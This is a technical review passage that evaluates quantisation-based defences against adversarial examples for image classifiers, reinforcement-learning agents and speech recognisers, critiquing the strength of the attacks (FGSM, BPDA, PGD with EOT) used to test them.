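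They also tested an attacker who has no access to the classifier and instead trains a substitute and attacks that. These tests used one attack per dataset. The table gives average accuracies for both settings.

| Data and attack | No defence | LQ-VAE | Defense-GAN | PGD training | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attacks on the classifier | 13.7% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 74.8% | 24.8% |
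| Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the classifier | 8.1% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 59.2% | 27.3% |
| CelebA, attacks on the classifier | 7.4% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, FGSM on a substitute | 34.4% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 72.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool on a substitute | 50.7% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| CelebA, Carlini-Wagner on a substitute | 57.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% | 81.5% | 75.7% |

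LQ-VAE has the highest average accuracy in every row except MNIST with a substitute, where PGD training leads by five percentage points. Its accuracy varied widely between attacks. On MNIST, it was about 97.5% under both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but 86.3% under FGSM, where Defense-GAN reached 88.6% and PGD training 92.6%. LQ-VAE did best under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner because these attacks keep the perturbation small, which left the encoder less to remove.

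DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also have no fixed limit on perturbation size, so accuracy is an awkward way to score them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting how large a perturbation they need, since an attack with no limit should eventually succeed every time. DeepFool still left one undefended MNIST classifier with 48% accuracy, so the attack was probably not working properly there.

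The comparison with adversarial training may have favoured the purifiers. Classifiers trained on FGSM examples kept only 1 to 2% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which suggests that the attack used those classifiers' own gradients. If so, it targeted the whole defence, while the attacks on LQ-VAE and Defense-GAN left out the purifier.

LQ-VAE's lead over Defense-GAN is also uncertain. Samangouei and colleagues had reported Defense-GAN accuracies of 98.8%, 95.6% and 98.0% for the same three classifier designs under FGSM on MNIST. In the LQ-VAE paper, Defense-GAN's accuracies are 90.4%, 88.5% and 86.7%. The two sets of results need not contradict each other, because the earlier classifiers were trained on Defense-GAN's reconstructions and the attacks were set up differently. But the gap between the two sets is several times LQ-VAE's average lead of 2.2 points on MNIST.

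Defense-GAN is also sensitive to its search settings. In one test on clean digits with 100 search steps, Samangouei and colleagues got 70% accuracy from one random start and 99.7% from twenty.

The LQ-VAE paper doesn't report accuracy on clean images with the purifier in place; its "no attack" column is for the classifier alone. On Fashion-MNIST, all three classifiers scored 89 to 93% on clean images without the purifier, and 79 to 82% with it under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. These attacks make only small perturbations, so most of the drop is more likely to come from the purifier's 64-bit code, which may be too short to record the details that distinguish similar garments. If so, LQ-VAE would lower accuracy by roughly ten points even without an attack.

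### One step through the purifier

For the full-pipeline attack, Kyatham and colleagues used BPDA with FGSM. The hard threshold has no usable gradient, so they replaced it with the smooth function used in training.

| Data | LQ-VAE | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.70% | 55.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.41% | 39.41% |

On Fashion-MNIST, attacking through the purifier leaves LQ-VAE's accuracy about 14 points below its average under FGSM attacks on the classifier alone. On MNIST the difference is less than three points. For one of the three MNIST classifiers, the attack that ignored the purifier was even slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 83.02%, compared with 83.70% for the attack that used it. An attack that takes the whole defence into account should be clearly stronger than one that doesn't, so the small difference on MNIST is probably due to poor gradients.

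The stand-in could have made them poor. Its slope with respect to a latent number is

$$\frac{d\tilde H}{d\hat z} = \frac{-2c\,\hat z}{(c + |\eta^2 - \hat z^2|)^2}.$$

At $\hat z = 0$ the slope is zero, although a shift of 0.68 in either direction would flip the bit. The slopes elsewhere depend on $c$. With $c = 1$, a latent number at the threshold has about twice the slope of one at 0.5. With $c = 0.001$ it has about 57,000 times the slope, so the gradient is negligible for almost every bit that isn't already about to flip. The paper doesn't give the value of $c$ used in the attack or state whether the hard threshold remained in place on the forward pass, as BPDA requires.

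Taking only one step also weakens FGSM. After the first few bits flip, the decoder produces a different image and the useful direction may change, but FGSM never recomputes it. Too large a step can even return a bit to its original value. For example, a latent number at -0.8 has the bit -1. A moderate push upwards moves it into the central band and flips the bit to +1, but a push of more than about 1.47 moves it out the other side, where the bit is -1 again.

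FGSM also tries only one perturbation per image. An image classified correctly under that perturbation may still be misclassified under another, so 83.70% is an upper bound on LQ-VAE's robustness on MNIST. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against using FGSM as the only attack. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps.

Another problem with the Defense-GAN comparison is that the two accuracies come from different attacks, so they don't show which defence is stronger. The paper cites the 55% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues found for Defense-GAN on MNIST, and says that "the same technique" leaves LQ-VAE with 83%. But the 55% came from an iterative attack that kept the L2 norm of the perturbation to at most about 4 in ordinary units, while the 83% came from a single FGSM step, presumably with the L-infinity budget of 0.3 used elsewhere in the paper.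 A conference poster by Kyatham and colleagues repeats the comparison.

### Are the gradients masked?

The paper makes two claims about gradients that are hard to reconcile. It says the binary layer's gradient is always zero or undefined, "thereby making a gradient based attack on the defense mechanism impossible". But when it presents the BPDA results, it says that LQ-VAE, like Defense-GAN, "does not rely on gradient obfuscation".

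The first statement is nearly a definition of gradient masking, and the paper's own gradient-based attack disproves the claim of impossibility by cutting accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 57%. The second could still be true, because a purifier can both block gradients and remove perturbations. It would then stay robust even if an attacker found a good substitute for the missing gradient. Showing this would take a much stronger attack than one FGSM step. The comparison with Defense-GAN doesn't show this either, because Athalye and colleagues counted Defense-GAN among the seven defences that obfuscate gradients.

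Kyatham and colleagues explain the BPDA result by saying that the attacked images still receive the same codes as the clean ones. They cite the theorem and the count of flipped bits as evidence. The theorem uses the mismatched norms, and the count comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which did not target the code but still flipped two or three bits in most images. They don't report how many bits flipped under BPDA.

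An attacker could target the bits directly by taking the code of an image from another class and running PGD on the encoder until the attacked image's latent numbers fall on the same side of each threshold as the other image's. This needs no gradient through the threshold or the decoder, because the encoder is an ordinary differentiable network. Furutanpey and colleagues used this general kind of attack on compressed classifiers. If the attacker could match the whole code, the decoder would receive the same input as for the other image, and the classifier would almost certainly give the wrong label.

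LQ-VAE's designers tried an adaptive attack, which many designers of purifiers did not, but designers' own attacks often miss weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen later defences whose designers had all tried adaptive attacks. Most of the successful attacks came from finding a loss function that suited the particular defence and improving it after each failure. LQ-VAE's code is public, so anyone could run the same kind of test on it.

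## Quantising the input itself: image patches, random codewords and control tasks

Some defences quantise the raw input, with no encoder or decoder. They replace each pixel, patch of pixels or sensor reading with the nearest codeword in a short list and pass the result to the classifier. This removes the biggest unknown in the earlier purifiers, which is how far the encoder's output moves when the image changes, so the perturbation budget can be compared directly with the codeword margin. For photographs the comparison is mostly discouraging. Rounding single pixels helps little unless their values already cluster, and the much better results for patches were measured against a weak attack.

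### Why codewords must be well separated

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether a codebook fitted to the data would do better than the evenly spaced levels of bit-depth reduction. Their algorithm takes the most common pixel value in the training images as the first codeword, discards every value within a set distance of it, and repeats with the values that remain. This keeps the codewords apart, so a perturbation rarely changes which one is nearest to a pixel. But the codewords must also represent the images well enough for a classifier to work, and the two aims conflict unless the pixels form separate clusters.

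Most MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). With codewords at those two values, the border between them is at 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the codeword only for the few pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours with no clear gaps between them, so any codebook fine enough to keep the pictures recognisable leaves many pixels close to a border between codewords.

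Chen and colleagues prove that rounding works in an idealised case. Suppose the true codewords are at least $\Gamma$ apart, every pixel lies within $\Gamma/8$ of one of them, and the algorithm finds each codeword to within an error $\nu$ smaller than $\Gamma/16$. If the attacker moves each pixel by at most $5\nu$, its distance from its own codeword is at most

$$\frac{\Gamma}{8} + \nu + 5\nu < \frac{\Gamma}{8} + \frac{6\Gamma}{16} = \frac{\Gamma}{2}.$$

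Every other codeword is then more than $\Gamma/2$ away, so no code changes. The classifier only has to tolerate the error $\nu$ in the codewords, which is a fifth of the perturbation allowed to the attacker.

They also give a small example of how this fails, in which an image is a single pixel between 0 and 1 and that range is divided into $m$ narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. With far fewer than $m$ codewords, stripes of both classes round to the same value, so no classifier can distinguish them. If there are about $m$ codewords, their spacing is as narrow as the stripes, and a small change moves the pixel from one class to the other.

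The group attacked the quantiser using BPDA with soft assignment as the differentiable substitute, running 100 steps on the greyscale images and 40 on the colour ones. The classifiers in this table were trained in the ordinary way on unquantised images.

| Data | Budget | Codewords | Clean accuracy with quantiser | Attacked, no quantiser | Attacked, with quantiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 98.8% | 0.0% | 75.4% |
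| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 2 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2 | 24.2% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 300 | 91.3% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| German traffic signs | 8/255 | 300 | 96.8% | 7.8% | 16.2% |

Retraining the classifier on quantised images improved CIFAR-10 accuracy considerably, to 68.5% clean and 46.7% robust with two codewords. The quantiser added little when the classifier was adversarially trained, however. At a budget of 8/255, such a classifier scored 45.5% on CIFAR-10 without the quantiser and 46.9% with 300 codewords.

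Without an encoder, some images can also be checked exhaustively. For each pixel, Chen's group list every codeword that the attacker could reach, then run the classifier on every combination. If the classifier labels them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. For an adversarially trained classifier on MNIST, this certified 96.4% of test images at a budget of 0.1, but only 25.0% at 0.2 and 4.3% at 0.3. Almost all of the decline comes from images with too many combinations to check. At 0.3, the group found a failing combination for 0.02% of images, while 95.7% had more than $2^{25}$ combinations, about 34 million, and went unchecked. Accuracy under the actual attack was 97.2%, so the true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 4% and 97%.

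The number of combinations also measures how much freedom the attacker has. In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels could change codeword, which allows $2^{47}$ different outputs. For CIFAR-10 with 300 codewords, the median was about $300^{276}$ outputs, or roughly $10^{684}$.

### Noise before rounding

Any quantiser is weakest at pixels near the border between two codewords, because an attacker can choose which side they fall on. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, address this by adding noise before quantising. Their defence, Randomized Discretization (RandDisc), picks new codewords for each image. It samples 100 pixels, adds Gaussian noise to them, and picks a few that are far apart in colour, two for MNIST and five for ImageNet photographs. It then adds noise to every pixel in the image and replaces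 each noisy pixel with the nearest codeword. Pixels that were close to a codeword nearly always round to it despite the noise. Pixels near a border round at random, so a small perturbation only changes the odds of each outcome.

Codewords drawn from the image suit its colours better than a fixed list. When Zhang and Liang used eight fixed colours instead, accuracy under attack at a budget of 4 (on the 0 to 255 scale) fell from 30.5% to 15.9%. But a perturbation can also shift codewords drawn from the image, in which case rounding to them doesn't remove it. If an attacker brightens all the sky pixels by 4, the codeword drawn from the sky is brighter by 4 too, and so is the output, even though no codes flip.

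### The certificate

Because RandDisc is random, a clean image $x$ and an attacked image $x'$ each produce a distribution of quantised images, $P$ and $P'$. Zhang and Liang bound how far the classifier's predictions can differ by how far apart these distributions are. Let $\gamma$ be the classifier's lead on the clean image, the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong one. The probability of any single outcome differs between $P$ and $P'$ by at most their total variation distance, so the lead shrinks by at most twice that distance. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound in terms of the KL divergence:

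$$\gamma' \ge \gamma - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P') \ge \gamma - \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P')}.$$

The correct label stays the most likely as long as the divergence is below $\gamma^2/2$. The lead $\gamma$ can't exceed 1, so this guarantee requires a divergence below 0.5. The bound applies to every classifier and every attack, because no processing after the quantiser can increase the divergence between the two distributions.

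Noise without rounding fails this test badly. For an image with $n$ pixels and $q$ colour channels, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a bound of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{nq\,\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

On MNIST, with $\sigma = 0.15$ and a budget of 0.1, this is about 174, or 0.22 per pixel. Rounding to fixed codewords at 0 and 1 reduces the contribution of a black pixel to about 0.0025, because the clean and attacked versions both almost always round to 0. A pixel at 0.5 still contributes 0.14, so the separation requirement also holds when expressed in probabilities.

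Even an entirely black image would have a total of $784 \times 0.0025 \approx 1.9$, nearly four times the limit. Zhang and Liang therefore shrink the image before quantising it. At a budget of 0.1, their settings reduce it to 7 by 7 pixels, and 49 black pixels total only 0.12. With shrinking, the certified accuracy on MNIST was higher than the undefended classifier's measured accuracy at every budget, though they plot the certified results without giving numbers. The undefended classifier was easy to beat at 0.1, where it scored 12.0%. On ImageNet, the certificate covered only budgets below 0.1 on the 0 to 255 scale, a tenth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

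The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the random draws and that the system classifies each image many times and takes a majority vote. The vote is correct with probability at least $1 - Ce^{-2m\delta^2}$ for $C$ classes and $m$ runs, where $\delta = \gamma^2/2 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. (The paper prints $\delta$ with the opposite sign, evidently by mistake.) With ten classes and $\delta = 0.1$, a 99% guarantee takes about 350 runs. The calculation looks for the worst shift of each pixel only at the extremes of the budget, which is accurate for small budgets but isn't a proof.

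Drawing codewords from the image adds $sq\epsilon^2/(2\tau^2)$ to the bound, where $s$ is the number of sampled pixels and $\tau$ is the noise level. With the stated settings of $s = 100$ and $\tau = 0.15$, this term is 22 on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, so no input could be certified. The certificates plotted at that $\epsilon$ must come from codewords fixed in advance, for which the term is zero, or from settings the paper doesn't give.

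### How much of the gain comes from rounding

Zhang and Liang attacked their own defence more carefully than most designers in this field. They replaced the quantiser with soft assignment and averaged the gradient over many random draws, as in EOT. They used 40 PGD steps with 20 draws each on MNIST, and 10 steps with 100 draws each on ImageNet. RandDisc kept 94.4% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. The results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs follow, with budgets on the 0 to 255 scale.

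| Defence | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise without rounding | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| RandDisc | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At the smallest budget, all the protection comes from noise. Rounding helps more as the budget grows, adding 18 points at a budget of 4. But when Zhang and Liang removed the noise and kept a soft version of the rounding, accuracy fell very low. For photographs, then, quantising pixels usefully supplements noise but is a poor defence by itself, which agrees with the results of Chen's group.

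The attack was weakened by using soft assignment on the forward pass as well as the backward one, because it then optimised against a substitute for RandDisc and the result might not carry over. The substitute was also nearly as flat as the real quantiser except near the midpoint between codewords. On MNIST, with codewords at 0 and 1, its slope is 20 for a pixel at 0.5 and about 0.000009 for a pixel at 0.3. Random noise moves some pixels into the steep region, and averaging over draws combines their gradients, but 20 draws may not be enough. Ten steps is also few for an attack on ImageNet. Zhang and Liang found that averaging more gradients made the attack much stronger, with diminishing returns by 100.

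Even so, it was a much harder test than an attack prepared without the defence. The two researchers also tested the soft version of their defence against three winning attacks from a 2017 competition, at a budget of 8 and with an adversarially trained classifier, and it averaged 71.1%. It scored 39.5% against their own attack, with the same classifier and half the budget. The noise and number of codewords differed between the two tests, so the attacker's knowledge does not explain the whole gap.

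### From single pixels to patches

Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, extend RandDisc from pixels to square patches. Their first version, pRD, cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, adds noise to them, and clusters them with k-means, using the cluster centres as codewords. pRD then adds fresh noise to each patch and replaces it with the nearest codeword.

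The argument for patches comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much detail a description of a given length can keep. Two codewords per pixel give a 2-by-2 patch 16 possible patterns, including checkerboards that hardly ever occur in photographs. A codebook of 16 whole patches can instead use every entry for a pattern close to those in real images. The regions that round to the same output then depend on which patches occur in images, whereas rounding each pixel separately divides the space into a regular grid whatever the images look like.

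Noise also flips large patches less often than single pixels, because only a small part of a random displacement points towards any one border. Larger patches give no such protection against an aimed perturbation. If two codewords differ by an amount $D$ in each of $n$ values, a patch that exactly matches one of them flips once the attacker can move every value by $D/2$, whether $n$ is 1 or 48. Patches resist an attacker better than pixels only if their codewords are further apart.

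The second version, swRD, slides the window across the image one pixel at a time. On a 32-by-32 image, a 4-by-4 window has 841 positions, and a pixel away from the edges belongs to 16 patches. Each of those patches has its own nearest codeword and so its own proposal for the pixel. For a patch $p$ with codeword $\hat p$, the defence averages the proposals with weights

$$w_p \propto e^{-\beta\|p-\hat p\|_2^2},$$

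so patches that fit their codewords well count for more. This removes the blocky edges of pRD and means that one flipped patch need not decide the value of a pixel. In practice, though, the average may be close to a choice of the single best patch. On CIFAR-10, $\beta$ is 0.1, and if pixel values run from 0 to 255, two patches with squared errors of 4,800 and 4,900 have weights in a ratio of about 22,000 to 1.

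Dong and Mao got the accuracies below on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD. MART is a form of adversarial training, and budgets are again on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Defence | No attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandDisc, 10 codewords | 82.6% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| pRD, 2-by-2 patches, 10 codewords | 62.8% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 45.3% |
| swRD, 4-by-4 patches, 25 codewords | 77.6% | 71.2% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
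| MART | 83.1% | 65.4% | 57.6% | 32.2% |

On MNIST, against a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.32, RandDisc scored 62.1%, pRD 89.9% and swRD 95.6%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, swRD with four codewords scored 88.8% without an attack and 57.7% at a budget of 8. The best RandDisc setting at that budget scored 83.6% without an attack and 47.3% under attack.

Some of pRD's advantage over RandDisc may come from the settings. With ten codewords, RandDisc encodes a CIFAR-10 image in about 3,400 bits and pRD in about 850, not counting the codewords. pRD is therefore also a much narrower bottleneck, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. Dong and Mao treat RandDisc as their own method with one-pixel patches, and give a noise level of 4. If RandDisc also ran at that level, it had an eighth of the noise that Zhang and Liang used on ImageNet, where they had found noise essential.

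Dong and Mao say that both patch methods have higher certified accuracy than RandDisc, but they plot estimates of the KL divergence and give no certified accuracies. To get the estimates, they sampled the codewords 10,000 times for a clean image and for one attacked version of it, and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each set. They acknowledge that the result is highly sensitive to the number of Gaussians. A certificate would also need an upper limit on the divergence for the worst attacked image, which one example can't provide. In the estimates, the perturbation got through mainly by changing the codewords, which accounted for nearly all of the divergence, and the choice among them contributed almost nothing. RandDisc had lower divergence than the patch methods at small perturbation budgets and higher divergence at large ones.

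### Was the attack on patches strong enough?

On these figures, an undefended classifier with a fixed image filter in front of it would beat adversarial training by 30 points at a budget of 16. Such a result needs to be tested with a strong attack, but the May 2023 version of the paper reports only PGD. It doesn't explain how gradients pass through the clustering and the nearest-codeword step, or whether the attack averages over random draws.

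In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues measure the strength of an attack on a random defence by multiplying the number of PGD steps by the number of draws per step. If Dong and Mao used one draw per step, their attacks had a strength of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, while Zhang and Liang's had 1,000 and 800. The attacks that broke five earlier random defences used between 4,000 and 100,000 gradient computations.

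The lack of averaging over random draws may matter less than the small number of steps. Gao's group reran those five attacks with a single draw per step, a smaller step size in most cases, and enough steps. Success rates stayed between 96% and 100%. Against one defence, which resizes and pads the image at random, 200 gradients achieved what had previously taken 30,000. Each step uses a different random draw, so a long attack averages over the draws anyway, which a 20-step attack can hardly do.

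The attack on patches must have had some useful gradient information, because it reduced RandDisc to 3.5% in the same experiments. But a gradient that works for pixels may point in the wrong direction for patches. If the attack used the straight-through gradient, it would be less accurate here, because replacing a 4-by-4 patch with one of 25 codewords changes the image much more than rounding a pixel does. The slow decline of swRD, which loses only nine points between budgets of 4 and 16, is also consistent with an attack that had poor directions. A fairer test would use soft assignment, run for a few hundred steps and recompute the clustering at each one.

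Theory doesn't settle the matter. Chen and colleagues say their argument against pixel codebooks extends to patches, but they tested only pixels, and patches from photographs may cluster better than colours do. Gao's group also prove, for a simple two-class model, that a random defence protects less as the classifier learns to ignore its randomness, and they saw the same when they trained real classifiers on the defence's output. Dong and Mao, by contrast, found that training on quantised images raised swRD's accuracy on SVHN at a budget of 16 from below 50% to 81.45%. The two findings may be compatible, since Gao's theorem counts only images that the system classifies correctly without an attack, and a quantiser discards information as well as adding randomness. Retraining also helped in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used a 40-step attack and no randomness. But swRD reached 81% at twice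 the usual budget without adversarial training, so it is more likely that the attack was inadequate than that the defence is this robust.

### Observations in control tasks

Quantising the input is more likely to work when the input is small. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* applies it to agents, programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The attacker alters only the agent's observations at each moment, such as the reported angle of a joint, and not the environment itself. Each dimension of the observation has its own small codebook, so every codeword is a single number and its margin is half the distance to the next one.

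The study tested quantisation on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and on Atari video games, using four attacks. "Random" adds noise, "Action Diff" pushes the agent's action as far as possible from the one it would otherwise take, "Min Q" steers the agent towards actions it estimates to have low value, and the fourth is ten-step PGD. Quantising reduced the damage, and combining it with robust training protected agents more than robust training alone.

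The best codebook size differed between tasks, as expected from the conflict Chen's group describe. In InvertedPendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart and fails once the pole leans by more than 0.2 radians. If codewords were 0.1 radians apart, an angle lying exactly on a codeword could shift by up to 0.05 radians without changing what the agent sees, but the agent would see only five different angles, perhaps too few to keep the pole balanced.

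The pendulum's observation has only four values, which helps the defence because the attacker has few chances to flip a code. This reasoning doesn't apply to Atari frames, which have thousands of pixels, although their flat areas of a few colours may cluster much as MNIST digits do.

The gradient-based attacks in the study are again only as good as the gradients they get through the quantiser, and random noise is a weak test. For the simulated robots, an evaluator could avoid gradients. With a budget below half the codeword spacing, each value can be mapped to at most two codewords, so the pendulum agent can receive at most 16 different observations at any moment, and a robot described by 17 values at most 131,072. Running the agent on all of these observations would find the worst possible action at each step. Chen's group could complete this kind of exhaustive check for MNIST only at small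 budgets.

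## Speech recognition behind neural audio codecs: an attack that uses the codebook

The exhaustive check that would work for the pendulum is impossible for speech, because a vector-quantised purifier can turn a ten-second recording into 4,500 codes. The evaluator has to search with gradients instead. The quantiser has no gradient, so the result depends on which substitute the evaluator uses.

Prescott and colleagues measured how much that choice matters by placing three audio compressors with learned codebooks in front of two speech recognisers. They compared an attack that ignored the compressor with two that went through it. One of those two, which used the distances between codewords, changed the conclusion about how many codebooks work best.

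### Codebooks in sequence

A neural audio codec is a vector-quantised autoencoder for sound whose encoder produces one vector for each short frame of a recording. Engineers built these codecs to compress audio and to turn it into tokens for language models.

A single codebook can't describe sound in enough detail. *SoundStream* (2021), which describes an early neural codec, gives the arithmetic. At 6,000 bits per second and 75 frames per second, each frame gets 80 bits, so a single codebook would need $2^{80}$ entries. Residual vector quantisation uses several small codebooks in sequence instead. The first quantiser rounds the encoder's vector, the second rounds the error left by the first, and so on:

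$$r_1 = E(x), \qquad q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k, \qquad z_q = \sum_{k=1}^{N} q_k.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $Q_k$ picks the nearest codeword in the $k$-th codebook, and the decoder receives the sum $z_q$. The depth is the number of codebooks, $N$. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each provide the required 80 bits and store only 8,192 vectors in total.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8, and the second contains -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If the encoder outputs 4.7, the first quantiser picks 4 and leaves a residual of 0.7. The second picks 0.5, so the decoder receives 4.5. With only the first codebook, it would receive 4.

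If an attack moves the encoder's output from 4.7 to 5.1, the first quantiser still outputs 4, so a codec of depth one cancels the shift. At depth two, the residual rises from 0.7 to 1.1, and the second quantiser's output changes from 0.5 to 1.5. The decoder's input then moves from 4.5 to 5.5, more than twice the original shift.

The second codebook can also limit the damage. A shift from 5.9 to 6.1 crosses the border between 4 and 8, so at depth one the decoder's input jumps by 4. At depth two both codes change, but the decoder's input moves by only 1, from $4 + 1.5 = 5.5$ to $8 - 1.5 = 6.5$. Adding codebooks therefore makes flips more frequent but less harmful, much as enlarging a single codebook does.

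Because of this, very different codes can describe nearly the same sound. *Finite Scalar Quantization Enables Redundant and Transmission-Robust Neural Audio Compression* (2025) reports such redundancy for a codec with another type of quantiser. The number of flipped codes is therefore a poor measure of damage to speech, just as it was for images.

*SoundStream* introduced a method that uses a random number of codebooks for each training example, so one trained codec works at many depths. Prescott's group could therefore go from strong to weak compression without retraining.

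### Three codecs, two recognisers and three attacks

The codecs were EnCodec, from *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022); DAC, from *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023); and Mimi, which *Moshi* (2024) introduced as part of a spoken dialogue system. The recognisers were the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The recordings came from the "test-clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of English speech. Depth ranged from 2 to 32 codebooks.

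The same number of codebooks can give different bitrates in different codecs. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) defines bitrate as the frame rate times the number of codebooks times the bits per codeword. EnCodec has 75 frames per second and 10-bit codewords, so six codebooks take $75 \times 6 \times 10 = 4{,}500$ bits per second. Mimi has 12.5 frames per second and 11-bit codewords, so it needs 32 codebooks to reach 4,400. In most of their comparisons, Prescott and colleagues used six codebooks for EnCodec and DAC and 32 for Mimi.

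Speech recognition has no single right label, so they measured word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{W},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $W$ is the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off now" and the recogniser writes "turn lights of now", it has deleted one word and substituted another, for an error rate of 40%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. Lower is better for the defender, the opposite of robust accuracy.

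After the recording was scaled to a peak amplitude of 1, the attacker could change each sample of the waveform by at most $\epsilon$. The attacks were untargeted, so any transcription error counted as a success. All three used the same PGD update but treated the codec differently.

| Attack | Codec while searching | Gradient through the codec | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Left out | None needed | 1,000 |
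| BPDA with EOT | Real codec, eight noisy copies per step | Identity | 500 |
| SoftVQ-PGD | Codec with soft assignment | Exact gradient of the soft version | 500 |

The first is a classifier-only attack, and the other two are full-pipeline attacks. Because the codecs are deterministic, the researchers added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.001) to the input to supply the randomness for EOT and smooth out the jumps at codeword borders. After every attack, they measured the damage by running the real codec with ordinary nearest-codeword rounding.

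Each attack used 100 steps of length $\epsilon/40$ from one random start. A sample can therefore move at most $2.5\epsilon$ in total, only slightly more than the $2\epsilon$ width of its allowed range. Longer runs or several starts might find more damaging perturbations.

Without a codec, PGD raised Whisper's error from 5.25% to 38.46% at a budget of 0.001 and to 76.78% at 0.005. It affected wav2vec 2.0 much less, raising the error from 3.94% to 10.06% and 17.38% at the same budgets. Uniform random noise hardly affected either recogniser. Even at 0.02, the largest budget, it raised Whisper's error only to 6.14%, so the damage from PGD depended on the perturbation's direction and not only its size.

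Perturbations at the larger budgets are perceptible. PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived speech quality, was 4.64 for the clean recordings. Under PGD, it stayed above 4 at a budget of 0.001 but fell to about 2.9 at 0.005 and 1.6 at 0.02.

### When the attack ignores the codec

At a budget of 0.001, with perturbations made for the recogniser alone, the word error rates were as follows.

| Purifier | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
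|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 5.17% |

For Whisper, the neural codecs removed between 82% and 89% of the errors that the attack had added. MP3 and Opus, two conventional audio formats, halved Whisper's error but made wav2vec 2.0 less accurate than it was without a purifier, evidently because compression at such low bitrates damaged the speech more than the attack had.

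That makes MP3 and Opus weak controls for the effect of a learned codebook. Prescott and colleagues chose them to match the neural codecs' bitrate, so that the amount of compression wouldn't explain the result. But the neural codecs preserve speech much better at that bitrate. On STOI, a measure of intelligibility that reaches 1 for undamaged speech, the neural codecs scored between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.84 for MP3 and 0.73 for Opus.

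The bitrates are not quite matched either. The paper's description of the experiment gives 4.5 kilobits per second for both formats, but its results tables give 8 for MP3, and *SoundStream* lists 6 as the lowest rate for Opus. A better control would be a neural codec of similar fidelity without a quantiser, like the VAE in the radio experiments.

As the two-codebook example suggests, the codec removed too much of the speech when it used few codebooks and let more of the perturbation through when it used many. In several combinations of codec and recogniser, the error was lowest at an intermediate number of codebooks, which is what a designer with only this test would choose.

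### When the attack goes through the codec with an identity gradient

The next table gives Whisper's word error rate under BPDA with EOT.

| Purifier | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 59.15% | 104.69% | 107.46% |
| Opus | 21.87% | 32.57% | 55.08% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 7.10% | 11.15% | 24.66% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 7.03% | 8.70% | 16.09% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 7.04% | 10.77% | 23.15% |

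With the neural codecs, wav2vec 2.0 had error rates between 5.2% and 6.9% at a budget of 0.005, and between 13.5% and 18.8% at 0.02. On these numbers, the codecs look very effective. At 0.005, Whisper made fewer than two extra errors per hundred words compared with clean, uncompressed speech.

BPDA missed stronger perturbations within its budget of 0.005, so its error rates for Whisper are too low. The classifier-only attack had produced error rates of 8.94% to 11.07% with the same codecs at a budget of 0.001. Those perturbations also fit within the 0.005 limit, so an attacker could submit them and do more damage than BPDA did. BPDA was run on only a subset of the recordings, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two attacks don't overlap for any of the three codecs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

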